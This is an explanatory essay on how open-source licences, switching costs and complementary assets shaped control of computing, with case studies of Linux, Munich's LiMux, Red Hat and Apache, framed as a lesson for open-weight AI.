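# Open-source software, cloud concentration and what the record suggests about open-weight AI

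## What open-source licences guarantee and how customers become locked in

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Two of the best-known examples are Linux, the core of an operating system, and Apache, a program that delivers web pages. Since the 1990s, open-source software has spread through almost every part of computing. Companies build products on it and governments run it without having to ask its authors for permission or pay them a fee.

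Control of computing has not spread as widely as open-source code. Much of the world's open code now runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and customers who could legally copy every line of a program often find it hard to leave the company that runs it for them. Whether open release spreads control is now also a question in artificial intelligence, where some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and supporters hope these will keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Part of the explanation for this concentrated control is legal, because licences govern some acts but not others. The rest is economic, and depends on what it costs a customer to move and who owns the things that free code needs to be useful.

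### What a licence grants

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the binary that a machine runs. Someone who has only the binary can run the program but can hardly change it. The GNU Project, which Richard Stallman started in the 1980s to write a free operating system, therefore defines source code as the form of a program that a developer would choose for making changes. This definition excludes deliberately scrambled code.

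The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so a seller may charge for copies. The rights must also be irrevocable for anyone who keeps to the terms.

*The Open Source Definition* of the Open Source Initiative (2006) has ten criteria, which set nearly the same requirements as the GNU Project's definition of free software. The two groups differ mostly in their reasons. The GNU Project holds that a closed program gives its developer unjust power over its users. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives a practical reason, that software improves quickly only if people can experiment with changes and share them. By the GNU Project's account, nearly all open-source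 programs also count as free, so the disagreement matters little for a question about market power.

Neither definition allows a licence to exclude business use or particular users. An open-source licence therefore cannot forbid a cloud company from selling a program as a service, however little the company contributes in return. Several database makers later abandoned open-source licences for this reason.

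Developers can release open-source software under a permissive or a copyleft licence. A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache licence, lets others build closed products from the code. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also lets others change and sell the program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source on the same terms. A distributor therefore cannot improve a copyleft program and sell the improved version as a closed product.

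Both kinds of licence give people the right to fork a project, which means starting an independent version from a copy of its code. This is the strongest protection an open licence offers against a bad owner, because if the company behind a project neglects or closes it, others can continue from the last open version. The company may put later versions under stricter terms, but it cannot take back rights it has already granted.

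People who fork an open-source program get its code but little else. The licence may require them to use a different name, and the GNU Project notes that the freedom to publish changes doesn't give anyone the right to join someone else's development project. They must find their own maintainers, persuade customers to switch and pay for any machines the program needs. The program's owner therefore has reason to worry about a fork only if somebody could afford to maintain it.

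### Copyleft and software that runs as a service

Ordinary copyleft requires developers to share source code only when they give someone a copy of the program. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* illustrates the resulting gap with a developer, D, who changes a program under the GPL. If D releases the new version, D must release its source as well. But D may instead run the program on a server for the public to use. Users send requests and receive results but never receive a copy of the program, so D can keep the changes private. A reply in a mailing-list thread, *gpl and web scripting* (2003), already called this the "webservices loophole". The gap mattered little while software reached customers on discs, but it matters much more when vendors normally sell software by running it for customers.

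The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, adds a duty aimed at D. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code free of charge. A rival or the program's original author can then use D's improvements.

The AGPL's duty to provide source code applies only to someone who modifies the program. The licence expressly confirms unlimited permission to run the unmodified program, so a cloud company that does this need not share any source. The duty also covers only the program itself. Cloud providers sell managed services, in which they install, run and maintain software for a fee, and much of the value lies in their own tools for creating accounts, moving work between machines and sending bills. If those tools are separate and independent works, the AGPL does not cover them.

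The GNU Project also acknowledges that having the source code of a program that runs on someone else's server does not give users control over the computing done there, or show them what other software on the server may be examining or changing their data. It sees no licence condition that would fix this and advises users to refuse such services for their own computing, but most businesses use them.

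### Why customers stay

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would involve too much money, time or risk. These are called switching costs. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to investments that a buyer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for another. For example, staff learn one program's commands, or an engineer writes software to work with one company's database.

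Suppose that a firm pays supplier A $100,000 a year for a database service, and supplier B offers one just as good for $85,000. Moving would cost $40,000 once, and the firm plans only two years ahead. The move would save $30,000 and cost $40,000, so the firm stays with the dearer supplier. In general, leaving out interest, it stays as long as

(A's yearly price − B's yearly price) × years < switching cost.

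A can therefore raise its price to almost $105,000 before the firm has a reason to leave. Over five years, switching would save the firm $75,000, which is one reason short budget periods favour the existing supplier.

The example also shows how open code can reduce lock-in. Suppose $25,000 of the $40,000 goes to rewriting the firm's software for B's different database, and $15,000 to moving and checking the data. If A and B both run the same open-source database, most of the rewriting disappears. The firm can now save $30,000 by spending $15,000, so it switches to B. The most that A could charge above B's price falls from $20,000 a year to $7,500. This benefit depends on A and B offering the same program in the same form, and it doesn't reduce the cost of moving data.

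Suppliers anticipate lock-in when they set their first price. They compete for new customers with low prices and charge more once those customers are locked in, which Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge, so lock-in does no harm, but Klemperer doubts that this is usually the case. Most theoretical models imply that lock-in raises sellers' profits and harms society. The limited laboratory evidence also points to higher profits, though Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the same field, adds that lock-in hinders customers from switching when another supplier becomes more efficient.

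Customers may also stay with a product because other people do. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The effect is direct with telephones, since each new subscriber is another person to call. With operating systems it is largely indirect, because more users attract more application programs, which attract more users. Such markets can tip towards one system because buyers want to join the system they expect to win, and their expectations help it to win. Compatibility weakens the larger system's advantage by letting users of a smaller system benefit from the larger one, so large firms often prefer their products to be incompatible with those of rivals. Klemperer thought that network effects favoured proprietary technology such as Microsoft's over open technology such as Linux when the open technology had no sponsor. A single owner has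 more incentive to set a low early price and promote the product than anyone has to promote a product that everyone owns.

A seller has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it makes more of a product. If the software that manages a data centre costs $500 million to develop, that comes to $5,000 a machine for a provider with 100,000 machines and $250 for one with two million. Both can run Linux for free, but no software licence removes the larger provider's cost advantage.

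### Lock-in, concentration and power over others

Lock-in, market concentration and power over other people can occur separately, and open code affects each differently. People often conflate them when they discuss "control" in computing.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of a needed resource. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures it by squaring each firm's market share, which is its percentage of the market's sales, and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 2,500, while four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent score 3,000, because squaring gives more weight to larger firms. Hovenkamp's *Merger Law* (2026) notes that American merger law still relies on this index, which reflects both how few firms there are and how unequal their shares are.

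Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points in such a market is presumed unlawful. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' shares, since (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab, so a merger of firms with 20 and 5 per cent would add 200 points. The companies can rebut the presumption, because the index is only an indicator of weak competition. The index also depends on how the market is defined. A company with 40 per cent of all rented cloud computing has a much smaller share of a market that includes the machines businesses own.

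Customers can be locked in even when a market has many suppliers. A country may have dozens of banks and still have customers who put up with a bad one because moving an account is a nuisance. Nor does lock-in always make a large firm larger. If a supplier has to charge old and new customers the same price, one with many locked-in customers gains more by keeping its price high than by lowering it to attract new ones, so smaller rivals can win the new customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to reduce large market shares. A supplier that can offer new customers a separate discount can compete for them while still charging its existing customers a high price. A market can also be concentrated without lock-in, as when a town has only two supermarkets but shoppers switch between them every week.

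Power over others is the ability to decide what they may do and to make it hard for them to refuse. Even a very small firm can have some of it. The GNU Project uses the term "tivoization" for the practice of making devices that contain open code but run only the manufacturer's own versions of it. Even if the manufacturer has a tiny market share and its customers can buy another device cheaply, it decides what runs on this one while they use it. An antitrust economist would see little to worry about, but the GNU Project sees an injustice. Their views are closer when a market is concentrated and its customers are locked in, because people who dislike a supplier's terms then find it hard to leave and have few alternatives.

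An open licence most directly limits a developer's power to stop others from copying and changing the code. It can also reduce lock-in, as the database example showed. Its effect on concentration is indirect and depends on what a competitor needs besides the code.

### Where the profit goes when code is free

The economist David Teece gave a general account of those other needs in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). The entry *Teece (1986)* in Copyright Evidence, a research catalogue, describes the paper as a theoretical model of who benefits from innovation. Often it is not the innovator. A chapter that sets out the same framework, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, begins with what Teece called the appropriability regime, which is how far the nature of a technology and the law let an inventor keep the profits from it. When imitation is easy, profit tends to go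 to the owners of complementary assets, the other things a business needs to make money from the technology, such as factories, distribution or a service network.

Some of those assets are generic. Anyone can rent or buy them on ordinary terms, so owning them brings no special advantage. Others are cospecialised, meaning that the technology and the asset depend on each other. According to notes on *Teece (1986)*, whoever controls the cospecialised assets has the advantage over the innovator.

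Open-source developers deliberately give up most of their legal protection against imitation. On Teece's account, the profit from a popular open program should go to whoever owns the scarce resources it needs. If server capacity were a generic good, hundreds of sellers would compete that profit away to customers' benefit, but if only a few companies can supply it at the scale and reliability customers want, they can keep much of the profit.

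Teece's innovator loses the profit to others. In *Strategy Letter V*, Joel Spolsky (2002), a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, described companies that arrange such an outcome deliberately. He starts from complements, which are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and petrol. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises. A company therefore gains when competition or a free product drives down the price of whatever its customers buy alongside its own goods. Microsoft licensed its operating system to many makers of personal computers, and competition between them made computers cheap, which increased sales of the operating system. Spolsky argued that IBM spent millions on open-source software because it was becoming a consulting company, and businesses that pay less for software have more to spend on consultants.

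A customer who will pay at most $100 for a working system, and must pay $40 for the software licence, has at most $60 left for the machines. If the software is free, the owner of the machines can charge up to $100. Whether it does so depends on how many other owners are competing for the order, so market concentration determines who benefits from free code. Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* applies this argument to cloud computing. In Rickard's account, Microsoft made hardware cheap in the personal computer era in order to sell software, and the owners of hardware now do the reverse.

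Spolsky's account also weakens Klemperer's point about Linux, because companies that sell an open program's complements can sponsor it. But the account should not be treated as a general rule. Spolsky's own examples include Sun Microsystems, a hardware maker that promoted both free software and Java, which let programs run on anybody's hardware. Spolsky argued that by making both software and hardware cheap, Sun left itself nothing on which to earn a good margin. *Laws of Tech*, a wider collection by the essayist Gwern, consists of cases chosen because they seem to fit, so it illustrates the strategy but doesn't show how often companies follow it or how often it works.

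One of those cases, which Gwern takes from the open-source advocate Eric Raymond, shows how a sponsor's interests can coincide with those of users. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC paid for the development of the X Window System, open software for displaying windows on Unix workstations. DEC's strategists feared that a competing system from Sun would become the standard and give Sun a lock on the market. Making X available to every manufacturer removed that danger and shifted competition towards hardware, where DEC was strong. DEC hoped this would help it sell workstations, and buyers avoided a graphics standard controlled by Sun.

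## Linux against Unix and Windows

In the early 1990s, a company that needed a powerful server often bought one that ran the Unix operating system. Sun Microsystems, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others each sold their own version of Unix for their own machines, and customers who switched versions usually had to adapt their programs. Linux was a similar system that ran on standard PC hardware and that no single company owned.

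Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux in 1991 as a student at the University of Helsinki. Strictly, Linux is only the kernel, the core program that lets other programs share a machine's processor, memory and devices. Companies and volunteers package it with other open software, much of it from the GNU Project, into complete systems called distributions. According to *Halloween II*, a leaked Microsoft memo from 1998, Linux had about 1,000 users in 1992 and 7.5 million in 1998. Over the same years the kernel grew from 40,000 lines of code to 1.5 million.

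### Why Unix customers moved

Linux had no licence fee, and PC hardware cost much less than the Unix companies' own machines. Microsoft's *Halloween Document I* (1998), another leaked memo, gives the example of Cobalt, which made small single-task servers and planned to sell them for around $1,000 each. A licence for Windows NT Server, Microsoft's server system, then cost $800 at retail. A free operating system made Cobalt's price possible, so the company paid programmers to work on Linux.

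Unix customers could also switch fairly cheaply. Their staff already knew most of the commands, and Linux followed many of the same technical standards. With extra software, it could run most programs built for two commercial versions of Unix on PCs. So for many of these customers, the yearly saving was large compared with the cost of switching. By 2005, businesses were replacing the Unix companies' cheaper machines with Linux servers, according to the research firm Gartner in eWeek's *Server Slam*.

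Each Unix company paid for its own development, whereas the companies behind Linux shared the work. The kernel's copyleft licence made sharing safer, because no rival could sell a closed version.

IBM became the most important of these companies, although it had a Unix of its own. In 2000 its chairman, Louis Gerstner, announced that it would invest $1 billion in Linux. Linux Today's *Ch@nnelWeb* report describes this as a bet that Linux could overtake Windows NT by 2004. Two years earlier, Microsoft's engineers had concluded that IBM's likely motives for backing Linux were that a free operating system would help it sell consulting and hardware, and that Linux might stop Microsoft from setting the next standards. They still thought IBM unlikely to back Linux soon, because its own operating-system teams would resist. Webster (2001), in *FairfaxIT*, adds that IBM wanted a way to bridge the gaps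 between its incompatible product lines.

The $1 billion also covered IBM's own products and marketing, so it was not a donation to Linux's programmers. Webster (2005), in *ZDNet*, reported a sceptic's complaint that IBM had no distribution of its own and that little of the money had reached projects such as Apache. An IBM executive quoted in *IBM and Linux* claimed the company had recouped most of the investment within a year. If so, Linux didn't depend on IBM's generosity, because the company had a financial reason to keep investing.

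### What Microsoft's engineers feared

The two Microsoft memos are called the Halloween documents because the open-source advocate Eric Raymond published them within days of Halloween in 1998. According to Chalmers, Microsoft's public relations firm confirmed that Vinod Valloppillil, an engineer at the company, wrote the first. Microsoft dismissed it as an engineering study that did not set company policy. The memos are therefore good evidence of what some Microsoft engineers believed, but weaker evidence of what the company decided to do.

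Valloppillil called open-source software a direct, short-term threat to Microsoft's revenue, especially on servers. He thought it unusually hard to fight because Microsoft would be competing with a way of developing software instead of a company that might fail. Others could always continue Linux, and large users could repair it themselves. When attackers began crashing machines over the internet, the internet provider UUNET installed a fix on its Linux servers within 24 hours of the first public attack.

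Valloppillil also recognized that Linux depended on servers doing standard jobs through standard protocols. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that machines exchange. Web browsers and servers follow one called HTTP, so a browser works equally well whether the server runs Linux or Windows. He proposed that Microsoft "de-commoditize" such protocols by adding features to them and creating new ones, to keep open-source projects out of the market. One of his examples was tying the internet's system for looking up machine names to Microsoft's directory of users and computers.

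Raymond saw this as a plan to lock customers in. Valloppillil presented several new features as improvements, but he stated openly that the purpose here was to shut out competitors.

### Where Linux spread

Linux's success was most complete on supercomputers. It ran on one of the world's 500 fastest machines in June 1998, 71 in November 2002 and 448 in November 2009, according to Command Linux, a website that compiles statistics. The last two machines without Linux left the TOP500 list in November 2017. LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest computer on TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list and still first on its November list (2026), runs Kylin OS, a Chinese system based on Linux.

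Market shares on ordinary servers depend heavily on what analysts count. For 2002, the research firm IDC counted paid licences but not free downloads, and gave Windows 55.1 per cent of new shipments, Linux 23.1 and Unix 11 (Bekker 2003, *IDC*). IDC also published shares by the value of the machines sold. On that measure, Windows first passed Unix in 2005, and Linux came third (Sinkevicius 2006, *Windows Server in 1st place in World Wide Server Market*). By the third quarter of 2012, Windows had 51.1 per cent of server revenue, Linux 21.5 and Unix about 17. Prickett Morgan (2012), in *Proprietary Servers Take Their Lumps, Linux Servers Float On Cloud 9*, suspected some guesswork in those figures, because one physical server can run several operating systems and some buyers install their own.

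Linux's measured share of the server market depends heavily on whether free copies are counted. Red Hat, which sells the leading commercial distribution, cited IDC figures for 2017 that put its own share at 32.7 per cent, second to Microsoft. In the same research, paid and unpaid Linux together had more than double the share of other operating systems.

Cloud providers also run Linux on a large scale, but the figures for the machines they rent out are second-hand and less reliable. In a discussion of research computing, Command Linux puts Linux's share at 83.5 per cent of machines on Amazon's main rental service and 91.6 per cent on Google's.

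Linux made little progress on desktop computers, though its kernel later became part of Android phones. In 2002 Windows had 93.8 per cent of shipments for desktops and other personal machines, Apple had 2.9 per cent and Linux had 2.8 per cent.

### Why the desktop was different

Valloppillil had expected this division. Professional administrators run servers and can cope with a system that is awkward to set up. A server often has one task, such as delivering mail, and an administrator can replace its software without employees noticing, while replacing a desktop system changes what every employee sees and does all day.

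To judge how ready Linux was for the desktop, he installed it on an old office PC. The basic installation took half an hour. Setting up the graphical display was harder because he had to know technical details of his monitor and video card. He also had to type commands to read a floppy disk. He then opened a Microsoft PowerPoint file in StarOffice, a rival office suite. Simple text slides came through almost intact, but the program nearly always ruined complicated ones. An organisation that exchanges such files with outsiders every day would find this hard to accept, however good the operating system was.

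Network effects also favoured Windows. Most desktop programs ran only on it, and their makers had little reason to rewrite them for a system with few users. Developers who did want to support Linux faced several competing sets of windows, buttons and menus, because nobody had the final say over the desktop as Torvalds did over the kernel. The freedom to create different versions helped people adapt Linux to special tasks, but it made the system harder to support as a single product for office workers.

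### Munich's attempt to leave Windows

Munich's city council tried to overcome these obstacles in a project called LiMux, voting in May 2003 to move to open-source software. Interoperable Europe's *Limux* (2008) explains that the city had to replace its desktop system anyway because Microsoft was ending support for Windows NT 4.0. Staying with Microsoft would also have involved a migration, so Linux's switching costs were less of a disadvantage. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, visited the mayor, and Microsoft cut its offer for 14,000 PCs from $36.6 million to $23.7 million, according to Linux Today's *USA Today* report. The city wanted to be less dependent on Microsoft, and the council chose Linux even though that plan cost more.

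Munich's move to Linux took until 2013. A case study by Ubuntu, whose distribution the city adapted, put the project's cost at €23 million and estimated that upgrading Windows and Office would have cost €34 million. Both figures come from a supplier rather than a neutral audit. The city never moved completely, so it had to support two systems. According to Silicon UK's *Munich approves 49 3 Windows 10 migration*, about 14,800 of 29,000 users had LiMux, the city's version of Linux.

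In November 2017 the council approved a return to Windows at a cost of more than €50 million. The Register's *Munich council* (2017) quotes a defender of the decision who said that users were unhappy and that about half of the roughly 800 programs the city needed did not run on Linux. Many others required workarounds. Softpedia (2017) reports that the city's IT chief disagreed, saying that Linux worked well and that his staff had already dealt with the complaints.

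Critics blamed politics for Munich's return to Windows. Mayor Dieter Reiter had led the push for it, and the two parties in his coalition voted in favor, while opposition parties including the Greens voted against. Linux Magazine's *Munich Plans to Ditch Linux and Go Back to Windows* points to Microsoft's lobbying, its new headquarters in Munich and a critical report from Accenture, a consulting firm and Microsoft partner. Reiter denied that the return was a reward for the new headquarters, according to WordDisk.

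Accenture urged Munich to adopt programs that work on any operating system, such as those that run in a web browser, according to Neowin's *Munich authorities considering a return to Windows after a decade on Linux*. That advice is hard to square with the idea that Accenture was simply working for Microsoft, because such programs would have given the desktop the kind of standard interface that helped Linux on servers. The missing programs probably caused real problems, and the change of political leadership probably explains why the council responded by returning completely to Windows. The available accounts do not show which mattered more.

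### Red Hat and the right to copy

Red Hat's main product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), shows how much control a company can have over software that others may copy. Customers pay Red Hat for support and updates. For years, people who did not want to pay could use CentOS Linux, which volunteers built from RHEL's public source code. It behaved almost exactly like RHEL but lacked Red Hat's name and support. Red Hat took over CentOS in 2014, and IBM bought Red Hat in 2019.

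Red Hat then ended CentOS Linux, in late 2021 according to Linuxiac's *Red Hat Restricts Access to Its Source Code*. It offered CentOS Stream instead, which gets changes before RHEL does and so does not exactly match any finished RHEL release. Companies that relied on a free copy of RHEL had to find another supplier or start paying.

Other developers almost immediately used the right to copy. Rocky Linux (2023) traces its founding in 2020 to Red Hat's announcement about CentOS, and AlmaLinux also began as a replacement for CentOS. Both were free and similar enough to the old system that users could switch relatively easily. In this respect the licence worked as its supporters had promised, because Red Hat could not stop others from making a new free edition when it closed its own.

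In June 2023 Red Hat made RHEL harder to copy by limiting the public source code to CentOS Stream. Customers could still get the exact RHEL code through a private website. The GPL permits this, because only people who receive a program are entitled to its source. SiliconANGLE (2023) described the new terms as an agreement not to redistribute the code. Strictly, customers may still pass on what they have received, but Red Hat can refuse to supply later versions to those who do. A company that depends on regular security updates would take that risk seriously.

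Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux both promised to continue. Rocky Linux pledged to support its existing versions for their full planned lives and to make new RHEL-compatible versions for as long as it could. The physics laboratory CERN, a large user of Linux, told its staff in *June news* (2023) that AlmaLinux's team already had short-term solutions and was talking to Red Hat about a longer-term one.

Customers kept the systems they were running, the right to change them and a choice of free replacements. RHEL itself was still free for individual developers on up to 16 servers, according to *Red Hats new source code policy and the intense pushback explained* (2023). Organisations lost an official free edition that matched RHEL and easy public access to the code others could use to build one. They also learned how much AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux depended on Red Hat. Both projects tried to reproduce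 each new version of RHEL, so Red Hat still decided what that version contained. The projects could have developed a fully independent system, but they would have had to do much more of the engineering themselves and persuade business software makers to support it.

### What would have happened without Linux

The clearest evidence that Linux lowered prices comes from deals in which Microsoft feared losing to it. Microsoft cut its Munich offer by 35 per cent. In 2002 it had set up a fund to discount Windows or give it away in large education and government deals. Bekker (2003), in *Newspaper*, quotes a Microsoft executive telling staff, "Under NO circumstances lose against Linux". Microsoft's top lawyer replied, in Linux Today's *Seattle Times* report, that the programme was lawful, that the quotation was out of context and that the company had used the discounts only twice in Europe since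 the previous July. Another Microsoft executive acknowledged in eWeek's *Microsoft Feels the Linux Heat* that Linux was one reason the company cut the price of a developer version of its database.

Buyers could benefit from Linux even if they never installed it. In 1998, Microsoft's engineers warned that the PC makers Compaq and Dell could demand cheaper Windows licences just by convincingly threatening to adopt Linux. The engineers also presumed that Linux was the reason Sun had just made its Unix free for non-commercial institutions.

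These cases do not show how much Linux reduced the average price. Microsoft's operating-system revenue rose by 12.4 per cent in 2002 despite any discounts, helped by an unpopular new licensing scheme. But customers told IDC that Microsoft's licensing was their third most common reason for choosing Linux, which suggests that Linux limited how far Microsoft could raise prices. The average price of a server sold to large American businesses fell from $13,523 to $6,471 between 1996 and 2001, though better and cheaper hardware could account for much of that.

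It is harder to establish whether Linux kept Microsoft from dominating servers, though in one part of the market it plainly did not. *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen, 2017) studied servers in large American businesses, focusing on those that handle shared files, printing and user accounts for office PCs. Windows' share of server sales rose from 20 to 57 per cent between 1996 and 2001, with most of the gain coming from Novell's NetWare. Linux still had less than 10 per cent and was used mainly for jobs such as delivering web pages.

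The study also tested whether Microsoft had a reason to do something like what Valloppillil had proposed. Microsoft sold operating systems for both PCs and servers. If it made rival servers work badly with Windows PCs, some customers would buy Windows servers, but others would buy fewer PCs because their servers had become less useful. The strategy would pay if

profit per server licence ÷ profit per PC licence > PC sales lost ÷ Windows server sales gained.

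Rough industry estimates put Microsoft's revenue at $766 per server licence and $40 per PC licence. Because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, the profit on one more server licence was about 19 times the profit on one more PC licence. Microsoft would therefore gain from giving up PC sales to sell more Windows servers if it lost fewer than about 19 PC sales for each additional server. Genakos and colleagues estimated demand from quarterly sales data and found that Microsoft had this incentive from the end of 1996 and that it was strongest around 2001.

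The economists' method cannot show whether Microsoft acted on the incentive or how much of its growth came from doing so. The European Commission concluded that Microsoft had acted on it, fined the company €497 million in 2004 and ordered it to give competitors the technical information they needed. Two of the three economists had earlier consulted for Sun, a rival of Microsoft, although the paper explains its method and checks the result in several ways.

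Microsoft might not have taken the rest of the server market even if Linux had never existed. Hong and Rezende studied why businesses chose Linux or Windows for servers and found that the popularity of Windows on PCs had no significant effect. They also found that methods that ignore buyers' own preferences greatly exaggerate switching costs, so some customers who appeared locked into Windows may simply have liked it. Without Linux, programmers and companies might also have put their effort into FreeBSD, a free, open-source system descended from Unix that makers of small servers were already building products from.

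Without Linux or a close substitute, Unix customers would probably have paid high prices for longer, and more of them would have moved to Windows. The evidence for this is fairly good, because Linux was cheap, familiar to Unix users and demonstrably replaced Unix machines. The claim that Linux alone prevented a Microsoft monopoly on servers is much weaker, because FreeBSD could have partly taken its place.

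## Apache and the companies built on the open web

Delivering web pages was one of the first things businesses used Linux machines for, and many of them used Apache to do it. Apache is a web server, a program that sends web pages to browsers. When someone clicks a link, the browser requests the page from the server. The server finds the right file, or has another program assemble the page from a database, and sends back the result. Anyone who publishes a website has to run a web server or use someone else's.

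### How Apache began

In early 1995 the most popular web server was one that Rob McCool had written at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. It was in the public domain, so anyone could change it. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache HTTP Server Project*, development stalled after McCool left in mid-1994. Webmasters, the people who ran websites, kept writing their own fixes and additions, but nobody was combining them into a new version. In February 1995 a few webmasters began to pool these patches, and Brian Behlendorf and Cliff Skolnick set up a mailing list to share them. The group began with eight members and published its first version that April, according to a history by the Apache Software Foundation.

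The project's website used to explain the name as a pun on "a patchy server", though History of Information notes that Behlendorf gave conflicting accounts of its origin. In a passage reprinted in Cybercultural's *1995*, he called the work "more an act of self-preservation" than an attempt to build a great product. The members needed a working server for their own sites, and sharing repairs took each of them less work than maintaining a private version. Apache was in effect a fork of NCSA's program. It was easy to sustain because its maintainers already had machines to run it on and did not need to win customers.

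### Apache's share of the web

Microsoft released a competing server for Windows, called IIS, at about the same time. The British company Netcraft surveys the web every month to see which server software sites use. Its *November 2014 Web Server Survey* (2014) reported that Apache had run more than half of the million busiest sites ever since Netcraft began publishing that figure. But Apache's share had been falling for years and had just reached a new low. Microsoft's position had weakened further by the end of the decade, when its software ran only 7.25 per cent of web domains, according to the *November 2020 Web Server Survey* (2020).

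Apache lost much of its share to nginx, a newer open-source server designed to handle many visitors at once with little memory. Netcraft's *February 2021 Web Server Survey* (2021) shows nginx leading on the web as a whole, but Apache still had 25.6 per cent of the million busiest sites, 2.4 points more than nginx. Two years later nginx had narrowly passed Apache there too, by 21.37 per cent to 21.18, but a company called Cloudflare had already passed both, according to Netcraft's *March 2023 Web Server Survey* (2023). Across all sites, Apache was down to 12 per cent in Netcraft's *March 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026). Cloudflare had 16.2 per cent in Netcraft's *June 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026), and nginx had 20.4 per cent in Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026).

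Counts of all sites are erratic because many web addresses have no real site behind them. OpenResty, a server based on nginx, lost 42.9 million sites in June 2026 and gained 39.5 million in July. Netcraft had earlier attributed OpenResty's large share to GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and uses OpenResty for those whose owners have not yet built a site. In November 2020, 36.6 million domains ran on 81,900 OpenResty computers, or nearly 450 on each. One company's decision can therefore look like millions of publishers switching servers. When Netcraft counted only active sites in February 2021, Apache still led nginx, with 25.5 per cent against 19.8 per cent.

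W3Techs (2026), which uses a different method, gave nginx 31.5 per cent of websites in July 2026, Cloudflare 29, Apache 23.1 and IIS 3.1. A site that uses several servers can count more than once.

A publisher that moves from Apache to nginx replaces one open program with another. Cloudflare competes with them by selling a service. Its machines receive visitors' requests, answer those they can and pass the rest to the publisher's server. That server may well run Apache, so Apache's decline is probably smaller than it appears in surveys. Cloudflare built its system around nginx, then replaced more and more of it with its own software. Its customers could download nginx for free, but they would need a worldwide network of machines to do what Cloudflare does for them.

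### Why no company controlled web publishing

In the 1990s, Netscape made the leading web browser and hoped to use that lead to sell expensive servers, according to *What Is Web 2.0* (2005) by Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books. If Netscape could decide how browsers displayed pages, web publishers would have a reason to buy the server that worked best with its browser. The plan failed because browsers and servers both became commodities.

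Apache helped defeat such plans because it kept to the web's open standards. If a browser maker added a feature that worked only with its own server, a publisher who bought that server would gain the feature for some visitors. But a publisher could still reach everyone through the standard protocol by staying with Apache, which was free. As long as many publishers stayed, the browser maker could not drop the standard without cutting its own users off from their sites. O'Reilly concluded that a supplier could do little to lock in users through software interfaces unless it controlled both ends of every exchange.

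Microsoft later came close to controlling the browser side of the web. O'Reilly's archive, *Open Source Software*, records him writing in 2000 that the company owned the browser market. Designers had to make their pages work in Microsoft's browser, which gave the company influence over how they wrote them. But it never gained similar control over servers, so it could neither decide who published nor charge every publisher for a licence.

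Apache was probably replaceable. NCSA's code was in the public domain, and another group of webmasters could have continued it. CERN, where the web began, also had a server, although McCool thought it too large and complex. If there had been no free server, publishers would have had to choose between products such as Netscape's and Microsoft's, and small sites would have cost more to run. The winning company might also have changed the web's protocols to suit itself, as a Microsoft engineer proposed in 1998. It is uncertain how far the company could have gone, because open standards would still have let rivals sell compatible servers.

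### How free software helped to build dominant companies

Web companies often combined Apache with three other open programs, a set known as LAMP. Linux ran the machine, Apache handled the requests, and MySQL, the database, stored information such as customers' names and orders. The P stood for PHP, Perl or Python, similar languages that programmers used to write the instructions for building each page. When a customer of an online bookshop searched for a title, Apache passed the request to a PHP program, which looked up the book in MySQL and put the price and description into a page for Apache to send back.

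A company could start and grow on these programs without paying for licences. Windows NT Server retailed for $800 in 1998, so at that price a company with 100 servers would have owed $80,000 for operating systems alone. Companies still had to pay for machines, network connections and staff, so free software removed only part of the cost of starting a web company. Internet service providers also benefited. In 2001 O'Reilly pointed out that they charged customers $19.95 a month for access to services based on free software.

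Free software cost every competitor the same, so it cannot explain why a few web companies pulled so far ahead. Data is part of the explanation. O'Reilly contrasts Amazon with MapQuest, which pioneered online maps in 1995 but licensed its map data from others. Yahoo, Microsoft and Google competed with MapQuest by licensing the same data. The suppliers were much harder to imitate, since one of them, NavTeq, had reportedly spent $750 million on its database of streets and directions.

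Amazon also began with data that its rivals could get, a catalogue from the company that registered ISBNs. But it added cover images and tables of contents, and its customers wrote about ten times as many reviews as its competitors' customers did. It also used customer activity to improve its search results. A new bookshop could quickly set up the same free software, but it would lack Amazon's ten years of reviews, and few people would write reviews for a shop without customers. The auction site eBay had a similar advantage, since sellers wanted to be where the buyers were.

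Google's advantage depended more on scale. It ran open-source operating systems on huge numbers of ordinary PCs, along with its own programs, which nobody outside the company saw. O'Reilly thought its closely guarded methods for automating these machines were a key part of its cost advantage. In *Freedom In the Cloud* (2010), Eben Moglen, a law professor and a lawyer for the free-software movement, offered an explanation of why search was so profitable. He called search a "complex service" because somebody has to collect and index pages from the whole web, and nobody had found a good way to spread that work over many small computers. People also reveal what they want when they search, which makes advertising to them far more effective. Google could spend the extra revenue on improving its search, which strengthened its position.

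Data, users and machines were complementary assets in Teece's sense, and rivals could not get them as easily as they could get Linux and Apache.

### What open-source software is worth

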